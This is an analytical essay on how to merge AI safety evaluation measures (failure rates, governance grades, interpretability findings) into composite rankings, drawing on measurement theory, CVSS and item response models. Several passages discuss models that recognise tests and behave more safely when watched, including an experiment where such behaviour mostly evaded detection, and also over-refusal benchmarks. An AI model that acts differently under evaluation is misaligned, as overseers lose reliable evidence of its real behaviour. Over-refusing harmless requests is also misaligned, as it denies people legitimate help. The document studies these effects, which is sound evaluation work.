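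Whether X ranks above Y depends on whether an 8% failure rate is worse than a C. If it is worse, the failure rate is X's weak point and puts X below Y. If it is better, both of X's scores are better than a C, so X ranks higher. Ranking X and Y by their better scores would instead depend on whether a B is better than a 2% failure rate.

These questions are easier than asking how many percentage points equal one letter grade, because they only require judging which level is worse. But they still require comparing levels on different measures, and neither the grades nor the test results can settle that comparison. Only separate thresholds for each measure, such as a grade of at least C and an error rate of at most 5%, avoid it, and they may not rank the systems that pass.

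### Failure rates and pass rates

A geometric mean seems better suited to combining two attack success rates, because both are proportions with true zeros. Suppose one system fails against 1% of attacks on one test and 40% on another, while a second system fails against 10% on each.

| | Failure rates | Geometric mean of failure rates | Geometric mean of pass rates | Arithmetic mean of failure rates |
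|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1% and 40% | 6.3% | 77% | 20.5% |
| Second system | 10% and 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The first system ranks as safer by failure rates, but the second ranks as safer by pass rates, even though both rates contain the same information. The theorem on products still holds, but it only covers multiplication by a constant, not the change from a failure rate *p* to a pass rate 1 − *p*. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way, because the mean pass rate is always one minus the mean failure rate.

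The geometric mean depends on ratios, so halving one test's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% fully offsets a doubling of the other's from 40% to 80%. Yet in 200 attempts at each test, the first change prevents one failure and the second adds 80. If the index uses pass rates instead, the same improvement hardly counts, because it only raises the pass rate from 99% to 99.5%.

Welsch recommends the geometric mean for pollutant loads and calls it relatively "prudent" because it makes one measure harder to trade for another than a sum does. This holds for measures where more is better, since a very low score pulls the product down. The reverse is true for pollution or failures, where a very low number is a very good result and can offset almost any bad result on another measure. With an arithmetic mean, a system that eliminated a 1% failure rate could add only one percentage point of failures elsewhere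 without worsening its overall score.

A failure rate of zero makes this worse, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. A system that never fails one test and always fails another would therefore beat a system that fails 0.1% of attacks on both. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes positive scores, but tests often produce zeros. Sometimes a zero only reflects a small sample, since no successful attacks in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

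The usual fix for zero rates in a geometric mean is to add a small constant to every rate, but the choice of constant can change the ranking. For example, one system might have failure rates of 0% and 40% on two tests, while a second has 2% on both. Adding 0.1 percentage points to each rate gives geometric means of about 2.0% and 2.1%, so the first system looks safer. Adding 1 percentage point gives 6.4% and 3%, so the second looks much safer.

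An arithmetic mean is usually the better choice for two rates that are both shares of attempts. Because they use the same unit, the conclusion doesn't need to hold when each rate's unit is changed separately. The weights can account for any difference in how much a failure on each test matters.

### Why normalising does not create a common unit

Index builders often try to make measures comparable by normalising them first. Min-max scaling gives the worst value in the group 0 and the best 1, and places the others proportionally between them. A standard score subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The World Economic Forum's 2001 Environmental Sustainability Index averaged standard scores, according to Welsch. Both methods produce numbers without units, but how much of one measure offsets a given loss in another then depends on which systems are in the group.

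With only X and Y in the group, min-max scaling gives X a 1 for its grade and a 0 for its failure rate, and gives Y the reverse. They tie at 0.5, and would tie however far apart their grades or failure rates were. Adding a third system breaks the tie, in a direction that depends on the newcomer. The letters in this table have equal steps and both measures have equal weight:

| Third system | Min-max average, X | Min-max average, Y | Standard-score average, X | Standard-score average, Y | One letter offsets, under min-max |
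|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 percentage points |
| Grade D, 60% failures | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 29 percentage points |
| Grade F, 8% failures | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 2 percentage points |

Nobody would choose either newcomer, since neither beats X or Y on anything. But the system with 60% failures widens the range of failure rates, so the six-point gap between X and Y counts for less, and the system with an F does the same to their one-letter gap in grades. A developer could therefore improve its position by entering a bad enough product in the comparison.

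Dividing every score by that of a reference system has the same weakness. Roberts recounts an example from Fleming and Wallace (1986) with three computer systems and five benchmarks. When they divided by the scores of system R, system Z had the highest arithmetic mean, at 1.07 compared with 1.00 for R. When they divided by the scores of system M, R had the highest, at 1.32 compared with 1.08 for Z. R had the highest geometric mean both times, because dividing all the scores on a benchmark by the same number is a change of unit, which doesn't affect how geometric means rank the systems.

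Adding up ranks avoids having to code the letter grades as numbers, but the result still depends on which systems are compared. X and Y tie with three points each, since each ranks first on one measure and second on the other. Adding a third system with an F and a 5% failure rate moves X down to third on failures, so Y wins. If the third system instead has a grade between B and C and a 60% failure rate, Y moves down to third on grades and X wins. In Welsch's example of three pollutants over three periods, comparing successive periods by ranks shows pollution rising twice, but comparing the last period directly with the first shows a fall.

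With fixed anchors, adding a system doesn't change how the others rank. An index might score an F as 0 and an A as 1, and score a chosen worst failure rate as 0 and a 0% failure rate as 1. But the choice of worst rate determines how much a percentage point counts relative to a letter grade. If the worst rate is 100%, the six points between X and Y are worth 0.06, less than the 0.25 for one letter, so X leads. If it is 10%, they are worth 0.6 and Y leads. The two systems tie at 24%. Welsch concludes that fixed reference values remove the dependence on the group but are always somewhat arbitrary.

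His fallback is to calculate many indices, with different normalisations and merging functions, and report how often each verdict occurs. Agreement among all the indices is reassuring, but if they disagree, the proportion supporting each verdict means little because it depends on which indices the analyst included. For X and Y, as for the published grades, it is more informative to state the point at which the ranking changes, which is when the step from C to B counts as much as six percentage points of failure rate.

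### Testing the Kardashev-style index

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale for AI systems that runs from fixed automation (AAI-0) to full artificial general intelligence (AAI-4), modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can use. It measures capability rather than safety, but its composite index raises the same question of how to merge different scales, because it combines ten measures, including planning, memory, coordination and the number of tasks completed per dollar.

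Each axis starts with a raw statistic *r* and two anchors: *L*, a strong baseline such as a well-tuned single agent, and *U*, a target such as the performance of a team of experts. The axis score is

*x* = (*r* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The index is the weighted geometric mean of the ten scores. Chojecki lists among its properties that it is "scale-invariant under axis-wise monotone transforms" which the calibration absorbs. In other words, any order-preserving recoding of an axis should leave the index unchanged.

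This is true if the recoding only changes the unit or the zero. When *r* and both anchors change together from *r* to *ar* + *b*, the *a* and *b* cancel. It is false for other order-preserving recodings, such as taking a logarithm. Suppose two agents differ only in planning and in tasks completed per dollar, and the anchors for the latter are 1 and 100. Both axes have a default weight of 1, so the product of the two scores decides which agent ranks higher:

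| | Planning score | Tasks per dollar | Score from tasks per dollar | Product | Score from its logarithm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second agent | 0.3 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The second agent leads on the plain figures, but taking logarithms puts the first ahead, even though the anchors mark the same two levels of performance in both cases. Chojecki's formula is a straight line, so it can't undo a logarithm. The claim would hold if the calibration were redesigned after each recoding to undo the change, but that would also make any merging function invariant, including an arithmetic mean.

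Raising the upper anchor *U* divides every system's score on that axis by the same number, so the ranking stays the same as long as no score hits the limit of 0 or 1. Raising the lower anchor *L* subtracts before it divides, which can change the ranking under a geometric mean. If the planning scores of 0.9 and 0.3 come from anchors of 0 and 1, raising *L* to 0.2 changes them to 0.875 and 0.125. With the plain figures for tasks per dollar, the products become 0.080 and 0.062, and the first agent takes the lead. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish the anchors and the raw statistics, and to keep the anchors fixed while a leaderboard runs. Publishing them would at least let readers repeat this test with other values.

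Zeros also cause problems for the geometric mean, which Chojecki intends to penalise lopsided systems. Chojecki notes that a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. The definition of AAI-1, the level for early agents like AutoGPT, includes a zero for self-revision, the axis with the largest default weight. Every system at that level therefore scores 0, and the index can't rank them against each other.

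The levels are less fragile than the index because they rely largely on a separate threshold for each axis. Recoding an axis in a way that preserves order doesn't change which systems pass its threshold, as long as the threshold is recoded too. But from AAI-2 upwards, a system must also show that its index grows as it spends resources on improving itself, so these levels also depend on how the ten axes are scaled.

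## What must experts be asked before the scores can be added?

Experts can supply the missing exchange rate between letter grades and attack success rates by comparing whole systems. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed when such comparisons justify adding scores. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, only requires a panel to rank profiles, each listing a system's level on every measure. System X's profile is a B, an 8% attack success rate, and an interpretability search that found no representation of being tested.

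With two measures, the aim is to find two value functions, *v* for grades and *w* for failure rates, such that

(*a*, *p*) ranks at least as high as (*b*, *q*) if and only if *v*(*a*) + *w*(*p*) ≥ *v*(*b*) + *w*(*q*).

Here *a* and *b* are grades, and *p* and *q* are failure rates. A value function assigns a number to each level of a measure, so that differences between the numbers reflect how much the panel thinks each change in level matters.

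### Which rankings a sum can reproduce

The panel's ranking must be complete and free of cycles. It must also meet further conditions, including independence, which means that when two systems share a level on one measure, their order doesn't depend on what that level is. If the panel ranks a 2% failure rate above an 8% rate for developers with a B, it must do the same for developers with an F. Adding scores requires this because the shared grade adds the same amount to both sums and cancels when they are compared.

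Another condition, double cancellation, concerns trade-offs between grades and failure rates. Suppose the panel ranks a grade of A with 5% failures above a B with 2%, so the step from B to A outweighs the three points between 2% and 5%. It also ranks a B with 10% above a C with 5%, so the step from C to B outweighs the five points between 5% and 10%. The panel must then rank an A with 10% above a C with 2%, because the two steps together outweigh all eight points. If it prefers the C with 2%, no way of assigning numbers to grades and failure rates will produce sums that match its ranking.

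Luce and Tukey also needed two technical conditions. Solvability requires the measures to be fine enough that the panel can match a difference on one with a difference on the other. The Archimedean condition rules out differences so large that no number of smaller ones could add up to them. A committee that ranks by grade and uses failure rates only to break ties violates the Archimedean condition, since no improvement in the failure rate makes up for a lower grade.

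If a ranking meets all these conditions, suitable value functions *v* and *w* exist, and the only other pairs that work are *kv* + *c* and *kw* + *d*, with the same positive *k* in both. The functions are therefore interval scales with a shared unit and separate zeros, which is the case where weighted sums give stable rankings. The shared unit comes from the panel's trade-offs. Solvability usually fails when every measure has only a few levels. Double cancellation then no longer guarantees that a sum can represent the ranking, and where one can, many different sets of values may fit.

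The ranking gives no reason to prefer a sum to a product, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, as Luce and Narens (1983) note of scales in classical physics.

### When the model recognises tests

When three or more measures all matter, independence must also hold for groups of measures, so the trade-off between any two must not depend on the level of a third. If this condition and the technical conditions hold, a separate test of double cancellation is unnecessary. But safety evidence can easily violate the independence condition.

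Suppose one system has a governance grade of B and fails 8% of its tests, while another has a C and fails 2%. If an interpretability search finds no representation of being tested in either system, a panel might reasonably prefer the second, because its low failure rate looks genuine. If both systems recognise tests and behave better when they do, the same panel might prefer the first, because neither failure rate is very informative and the better-governed developer is more likely to catch problems later. In each case the interpretability finding is the same for both systems, so it adds the same amount to both totals. A sum must therefore rank the systems the same way in both cases, and cannot represent this panel's view whatever values or weights are chosen.

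A failure rate that merely counts for less when the model recognises tests does not always cause this problem. If the panel considered only the failure rate and the finding, it could still prefer a lower rate in every case, and recoding the overall score could often make it a sum again. When the grade is included, the panel's preference between two systems can reverse, which recoding can't undo.

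One remedy is to redefine the measures. Suppose, as before, that suppressing Y's representation of being tested raises its attack success rate from 2% to 9%. The panel could use 9% as Y's failure rate and drop the interpretability finding as a separate measure. X would then be better on both remaining measures, with a B and 8% against Y's C and 9%, so nobody would need to choose weights. This assumes that the suppression did no other damage to Y and that the search of X did not miss a similar representation.

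### Building the value functions

Suppose instead that a panel has checked its trade-offs and found that they don't depend on the interpretability finding. It can then build a score in stages, starting by choosing a worst level for each measure, valued at 0, and a best level, valued at 1. For governance these might be F and A, and for the attack success rate 20% and 0%. For the interpretability finding, the worst level is that the model has an internal representation of being tested and gives more harmful answers when it is suppressed. The best level is that a search finds no such representation.

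For a continuous measure, the panel can assign values to the levels between the endpoints by bisection. It chooses the failure rate that lies halfway in value, so that improving from 20% to that rate matters as much as improving from there to 0%. If the panel answers 10%, and then gives 15% and 5% as the midpoints of the two halves, a straight line fits the relation between failure rate and value. X's 8% then gets a value of 0.6 and Y's 2% gets 0.9. A panel that cared more about eliminating the last few failures might put the halfway point at 5%. With straight lines between the three points, X would get 0.4 and Y would get 0.8.

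Bisection does not suit letter grades, because there may be no letter halfway between two others. MACBETH, a method developed by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick, uses verbal judgements instead. For each pair of levels, the panel says whether the difference in attractiveness is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Each level then gets a number, chosen so that every difference in a stronger category is larger than every difference in a weaker one.

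Suppose the panel calls the steps from F to D and from B to A weak, and the steps from D to C and from C to B moderate. It calls every difference of two letters strong, every difference of three very strong, and the difference between F and A extreme. Values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for F, D, C, B and A satisfy all these judgements, so X gets 0.8 for its B and Y gets 0.5 for its C. But the judgements also allow any value for a B between about 0.67 and 1, so the categories alone do not determine the value, and the panel has to choose one within that range.

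MACBETH also checks whether any set of numbers fits the panel's answers. If a panel called the step from C to B moderate but the larger difference between C and A only weak, it would have contradicted itself. Other contradictions are harder to spot because each answer looks reasonable alone. A panel might judge the step from B to A larger than the step from D to C, and the step from C to B larger than the step from F to D, yet put the difference between C and A in a weaker category than the difference between F and C. The first two judgments imply that the difference between C and A is the larger one, so the third contradicts them. Software can find such conflicts by testing all the inequalities at once.

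Experts don't need to be asked such questions about the interpretability finding here, because it has only two levels. X gets 1 and Y gets 0. The finding's weight alone will determine how much it matters.

### Setting and checking swing weights

To set the weights, the panel imagines a system at the worst level on every measure and decides which measure it would most like to move to its best level. Suppose it chooses the attack success rate and gives that improvement 100 points. It then scores the other improvements relative to this one. Raising the governance grade from F to A might get 40 points, and replacing the troubling interpretability finding with a clean one might get 60. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.2 for governance, 0.5 for the attack success rate and 0.3 for the finding.

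A second panel might accept the same values but give the three swings 10, 100 and 20 points:

| | X's value | Y's value | First panel's swing | Second panel's swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance grade, F to A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Attack success rate, 20% to 0% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Interpretability finding, worst to best | 1 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Weighted score | | | X 0.76, Y 0.55 | X 0.68, Y 0.73 |

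For the first panel, X scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.76, and the same calculation gives Y 0.55. The second panel ranks Y first. Both panels have read the same evidence and agree on the value of every level, so they disagree only about the swings.

The panels should then check what their weights imply in direct comparisons. For the first panel, the step from C to B is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and one percentage point of attack success rate is worth 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the step offsets 2.4 points. If the interpretability finding is the same for both systems, the panel should be indifferent between a C with a 5% attack success rate and a B with 7.4%, and also between a C with 15% and a B with 17.4%. If it accepts the first comparison but rejects the second, a straight line is probably the wrong value function for the attack success rate.

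The difference between a clean and a troubling finding counts as much as 12 percentage points of failure rate for the first panel and 4 for the second. So, given equal grades, the first panel should be as happy with a clean finding and a 14% failure rate as with a troubling finding and a 2% rate. Some members may well disagree, and they would then have to revise the 60 points. The first panel puts X ahead of Y only because of the finding. X's failure rate is six points worse than Y's, and its better grade makes up for only 2.4 of those points.

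### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

People who build indices often skip these questions and ask how important each measure is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that people who do this misunderstand what a weight does in a sum. The ratio of two weights determines how much one measure must improve to make up for losing one unit on the other, whatever the starting levels. A weight is therefore part of an exchange rate, and it has to change whenever the unit or range of its measure changes.

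Suppose the first panel decides that no system with an attack success rate above 10% is worth considering, and rescales that measure to run from 10% to 0%. X's value on the measure falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and Y's from 0.9 to 0.8. If the panel keeps its old weights, X scores 0.56 overall and Y 0.50, so X's lead shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. If the worst level were 8% instead, Y would overtake X, at 0.475 to 0.46. The systems and the panel's opinions haven't changed, but halving the range to 10 points while keeping the weight has doubled the value of each percentage point.

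If the panel had answered the swing question again, it should have given the move from 10% to 0% only 50 points, because on a linear scale that move is worth half the old swing. The swings would then be 40, 50 and 60, and X would lead by 42 points before normalising, as it did with the original range. A panel asked "How important are test results compared with governance?" would have had no reason to change its answer when the range changed.

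Munda and Nardo recommend calculating weights from trade-offs alone. With *N* measures, a panel makes *N* − 1 judgements of indifference, which determine the weights when combined with the requirement that the weights add up to 1. The first panel would get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 again if it judged that a move from C to B offsets 2.4 points and that the finding offsets 12. Munda and Nardo consider this the only method with an unambiguous interpretation. That seems too strict, because a swing question also specifies the change being valued, provided the panel pays attention to that change. But they are right that the task is demanding. They add that it requires scores without uncertainty, and Y's 2% is uncertain.

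They also accept that people may want weights to express importance. For this they recommend rules that compare systems in pairs and add up the weights of the measures on which each system is better, ignoring the size of the differences. If the first panel had meant its weights of 40, 100 and 60 to express importance, X and Y would tie at 100 each, since X is better on governance and the finding, and Y is better on the attack success rate.

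### A precedent from software security

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Many security teams use it to decide what to fix first, and its history shows how a field can respond to criticism of its arithmetic. In version 3, analysts describe a flaw on eight base metrics, such as whether an attacker needs physical access or can work over a network. Each metric has a few ordered categories, which a formula converts to numbers and combines.

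Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, summarise a critique that Jonathan Spring had co-written a year earlier. According to the critique, the base score formula treats ordered categories as ratio-scale numbers without justification. For example, an attack from an adjacent network counts as 0.62, and nobody has explained why. Assigning such numbers also creates exchange rates between unrelated metrics, such as confidentiality and the complexity of an attack.

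Mell and colleagues agree that this kind of arithmetic is usually invalid, but defend using the scores to rank flaws. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 common profiles, which cover 90% of the flaws in a US government database. The researchers combined the answers into one set of constraints and looked for scores that satisfied them and were as close as possible to the published ones. The published scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

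This is good evidence that the formula roughly reproduces the experts' ordering of those 66 profiles. It is weaker evidence for the spacing of the scores, because many sets of scores can satisfy the same constraints and the researchers chose the one most favourable to CVSS. They also did not test the formula on the thousands of rarer profiles.

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how FIRST, the association of incident response teams that owns CVSS, asked experts about whole profiles first. It grouped 15 million possible profiles into 270 sets and asked experts to compare profiles representing each set. It then ranked the sets with the Elo algorithm, which chess organisations use to rate players from their game results. The final score comes mainly from a table with one entry per set.

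This fixes the most serious fault, because the main ordering no longer depends on numbers someone assigned to individual categories. A table also does not require independence, so how much one metric matters can depend on the others. FIRST did not need to test for double cancellation, because it was not trying to justify a sum.

The new scores still do not measure how much more severe one set is than another. A gap in Elo points predicts how often experts will call one set more severe. If all of them agree that one set is only very slightly worse, the gap can be large. FIRST then fitted the sets into the severity bands of version 3, treating each band as a separate scoring system. "Critical" has 11 available scores and "low" has 39, so a step of 0.1 need not represent the same difference in severity in both.

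The scoring also still involves some arithmetic on ordered categories. Five members of the maintaining group marked where the boundaries between severity bands should fall in the ranking, and FIRST averaged their choices. A median would have avoided treating each place in the ranking as an equal step. Within each set, a further correction lowers the score of profiles below the most severe one. The correction grows with a profile's distance from the top of its set, counted in steps between ordered categories. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which applies CVSS to add-on skills for AI agents, sets out the calculation. FIRST intends the correction to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so it should do little harm.

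So version 4.0 is better suited to ranking flaws by severity than to saying that one is twice as severe as another, or to averaging over several flaws. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem by using the sets to look up a verbal severity rating and leaving out the numerical scores. Many organisations still use version 3, which *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes as the most widely used version.

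### Whose answers count

Five members of a group of more than 30 chose the severity bands, and their choices affect everyone who uses the ratings. Experts can judge how hard an attack is, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much harm to one group offsets a benefit to another. A panel rating AI systems could therefore ask technical experts to define the levels and the body responsible for the decision to set the swings.

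Different bodies may also need different weights. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes separate decision trees for organisations that write software, run it or coordinate responses to flaws. The trees' inputs and outputs are words, such as a recommendation to defer action. Any difference between two groups' trees should have a documented reason. Similarly, a school choosing a chatbot and a regulator inspecting its developer could use the same value functions for X and Y but weight the swings differently.

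Averaging the two panels' scores gives about 0.72 for X and 0.64 for Y. X wins because the first panel prefers it by 0.21, while the second prefers Y by only 0.05. Averaging assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same to both panels, but it may not, just as some reviewers use more of a grading scale than others. Normalising each panel's scores to run from 0 to 1 does not solve this problem.

Finding out why the panels disagree is more useful. If the second panel gave the finding only 20 points because it doubts that suppression reveals how Y behaves outside tests, more evidence could change its mind, and the analyst should ask the panel for a probability as well as a value. If the panels agree about Y's behaviour but disagree about how much it matters, more testing won't resolve the disagreement.

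If one expert ranks a security flaw above another and a second expert reverses them, the procedure in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2021) replaces their two votes with one vote that the flaws are equal. But two experts who strongly disagree about which of two AI systems is safer have not given any evidence that the systems are equally safe.

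Mell's experiment also shows how much one person's answers can vary. Three security researchers, none of them an experienced vulnerability analyst, each ranked the same 65 CVSS profiles in three separate sessions. Two sessions by the same person conflicted on 440 pairs of profiles on average, and sessions by different people conflicted on 622. These counts are 21% and 30% of the 2,080 possible pairs, but Mell reports about 11% and 15%, perhaps because the counts include each pair twice. Mell suggests that each expert repeat the exercise three times.

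Only about a tenth of the questions recurred between two sessions that Mell compared, so most of the conflicts are between rankings that the answers implied, not between two answers to the same question. Spring and colleagues cite earlier research in which practising analysts also interpreted the elements of CVSS inconsistently. According to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), most evaluators know about the system's problems and still find it useful.

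Inconsistency matters more when the result is close. With the failure rate's swing at 100 points, the second panel would switch from Y to X if it gave the finding 28 points instead of 20, a change that could easily occur between two sessions. The first panel would have to lower its 60 points to below 18 for Y to lead.

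## Can a statistical model supply the common scale?

Since experts' answers can change from one session to the next, an analyst might prefer to get the common scale from the data. One way is to use an item response model, which assumes that all of a test-taker's answers reflect a single latent trait, a quantity that can't be observed directly. Here the test-takers are AI systems, and the test items are attacks, benchmark questions and reviewers' grades.

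Adding up passes also requires such assumptions. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a sum score is itself a measurement model in which every item counts equally.

### One trait and two kinds of item

For items that a system passes or fails, researchers often use the two-parameter logistic model:

P(pass) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here θ is the system's position on the trait. The item's difficulty *b* is the position at which a system has a 50% chance of passing, and its discrimination *a* is how sharply the chance rises around that point. A system two units above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if *a* is 1, but 60% of the time if *a* is 0.2.

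An ordered grade needs one discrimination *g* and a separate threshold for each boundary between grades. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) describes a model of this kind, which one can write as

P(grade *k* or better) = σ(*g*(θ − *c*ₖ)).

The probability of exactly a B is the probability of a B or better minus the probability of an A. The thresholds *c*ₖ need not be evenly spaced, so the analyst estimates the gaps between letters instead of assuming them.

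A mixed model uses the same θ in both equations. The analyst combines the equations by multiplying the probabilities of all the results, which assumes the results are independent once θ is fixed. The AI Safety Index would violate this assumption because its reviewers read benchmark results before grading.

Suppose testers tried the same 100 attacks on systems X and Y, all equally difficult and with a discrimination of 1. X resisted 92 and Y resisted 98. In the mixed model, a system's estimated θ rises with the number of attacks it resisted plus a contribution from its grade. For a B, this contribution is

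*g* × (1 − P(A) − P(B or better)),

which must lie between −*g* and *g*, as it must for any other grade. X can overtake Y only if its grade contributes over 6 more than Y's does, so *g* must be greater than 3. In other words, the grade must discriminate more than three times as sharply as an attack. If the testers had tried 1,000 attacks and found the same rates, *g* would have to exceed 30. How much governance counts therefore depends on how many attacks the testers happened to run.

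### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave each language model up to eight estimated abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete scores, looking for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations.

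A single factor explained 47% of the variance between the models' abilities and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by rewarding a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it correlates negatively with ability on the other two (−0.77 to −0.67).

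Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two factors but less sure about the third. They warn that the factors' names only summarise which benchmarks group together. For example, AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the suite that judge responses by string matching, so the "contextual harm" factor might partly reflect a shared judging method.

They also examined averaging benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions as models become stricter. With HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scored as their designers intended, the mean correlation between pairs of benchmarks was −0.18. A short test of 25 items, chosen adaptively for each model, ranked the models with a correlation of 0.79 to their ranking on the full average. When OR-Bench-Hard was reversed so that all three scores rose with strictness, the mean correlation between pairs rose to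 0.78 and the short test's correlation with the full ranking rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the accuracy of 25 randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any more sophisticated method of choosing items produced.

So an average can hide what its components have in common. In the original average, a model that refuses more of everything scores higher on two benchmarks and lower on the third. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness well but is a bad measure of safety for anyone who also wants harmless questions answered. That person needs the original directions, in which the benchmarks conflict, and has to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer. The factor analysis reveals the conflict but can't show how to resolve it. Fonseca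 Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately.

In another experiment relevant to System Y, they told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When models followed this instruction on every item, their estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units. A check for improbable patterns of answers caught only 35% of these runs, because a model that is more cautious throughout a test looks like a stricter model. Comparing the new estimate with an older one for the same model caught 84%, but this wouldn't help with a model that has always behaved better on tests. A latent-trait model would use Y's 2% without correction.

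### Reviewers with different thresholds

Latent-trait models are more clearly useful for correcting differences between reviewers. V-Dem, a project that rates countries' political institutions, has experts grade matters such as freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). Two experts may grade the same conditions differently, one choosing "mostly respected" and the other "somewhat respected". To handle this, V-Dem assumes that each expert perceives a country's true position with some error, then picks a category using personal thresholds (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*). Its model estimates the thresholds and the typical size of each expert's errors, and gives more weight to experts whose errors are smaller.

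The analyst needs experts who have rated the same cases to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or a badly run country. Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, so the project creates overlap by having some experts also rate a second country over a long period and some rate several other countries for a single year. It also asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that require no local knowledge. If one expert gives a vignette a 3 and another gives it a 2, they probably have different thresholds, since both read the same description.

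When there is little overlap, the results depend heavily on prior assumptions. A standard prior pulled the Netherlands' scores for most periods towards the middle of the scale, although experts had generally rated the country highly. Pemstein and colleagues now centre the prior for each case on the experts' average rating. When the data are too thin to reveal different thresholds, the model mostly reproduces this average, which it was meant to improve on.

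The AI Safety Index has seven reviewers, one more than the median number of experts that *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports per V-Dem rating. But V-Dem can learn about its experts from their ratings of many countries over long periods, whereas the index covers only nine companies. Even if all seven reviewers graded every company, they would produce only 63 grades in a domain. With thirteen possible grades, each reviewer has twelve thresholds, so a model would have to estimate 84 thresholds as well as the companies' positions.

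A simpler model might be feasible. It could merge the grades into five letters and allow reviewers to differ in strictness but not in the spacing between grades. It would have 18 numbers to estimate: nine company positions, four thresholds and seven levels of strictness, less two that are fixed by convention. This could correct for a harsh reviewer and show how uncertain the ranking is. It still couldn't establish how far below the others a company lies if every reviewer gives it an F. The institute could ask each reviewer to grade ten invented companies as well. This would add 70 grades, and reusing the same descriptions each year would make panels from different years easier to compare.

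### Where the equal intervals come from

V-Dem describes its main estimates as interval-level, and a logistic model also appears to put systems on an interval scale. The usual objection is that the spacing comes from the assumed response curve. Suppose we replace θ with φ = e^θ, and each difficulty *b* with *d* = e^*b*. The two-parameter model becomes

P(pass) = φ^*a*/(φ^*a* + *d*^*a*).

This gives every system the same chance of passing every item as before, so no test result could favour one version over the other. For an item with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1:

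| | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on θ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position on φ | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Chance of passing | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The systems are evenly spaced on θ, but on φ the second gap is 2.7 times the first. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) gives a more general way to build such equivalent models, by changing the trait's scale and adjusting the response curves to match. Bond and Lang used the same freedom to change the scale when they reversed the happiness rankings.

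Frederic Lord, who told the story about the football numbers, used this freedom in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974). He found in six sets of test data that harder items also tended to discriminate more sharply. He considered this unpleasant and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes the pattern. V-Dem similarly converts its estimates back to the experts' original scale, and Pemstein and colleagues warn that this conversion can distort the distances between countries.

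Analysts also choose the zero and the unit of θ by convention, usually setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in the sample they used to fit the model. According to *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), a score of 0 is therefore "a statement about other examinees". If analysts refit the model after developers release safer systems, an unchanged system's score can fall.

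A logistic scale can describe the data well without showing that each step along it is an equal improvement in safety. Defenders of the interval reading can reply that the logistic curve isn't wholly arbitrary. We can choose a scale that gives a single item's curve any rising shape, but there may be no scale on which the curves for hundreds of items are all logistic, so finding one is a real discovery. The data can also rule out simpler models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks using statistical tests.

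### Anchoring the scale outside the data

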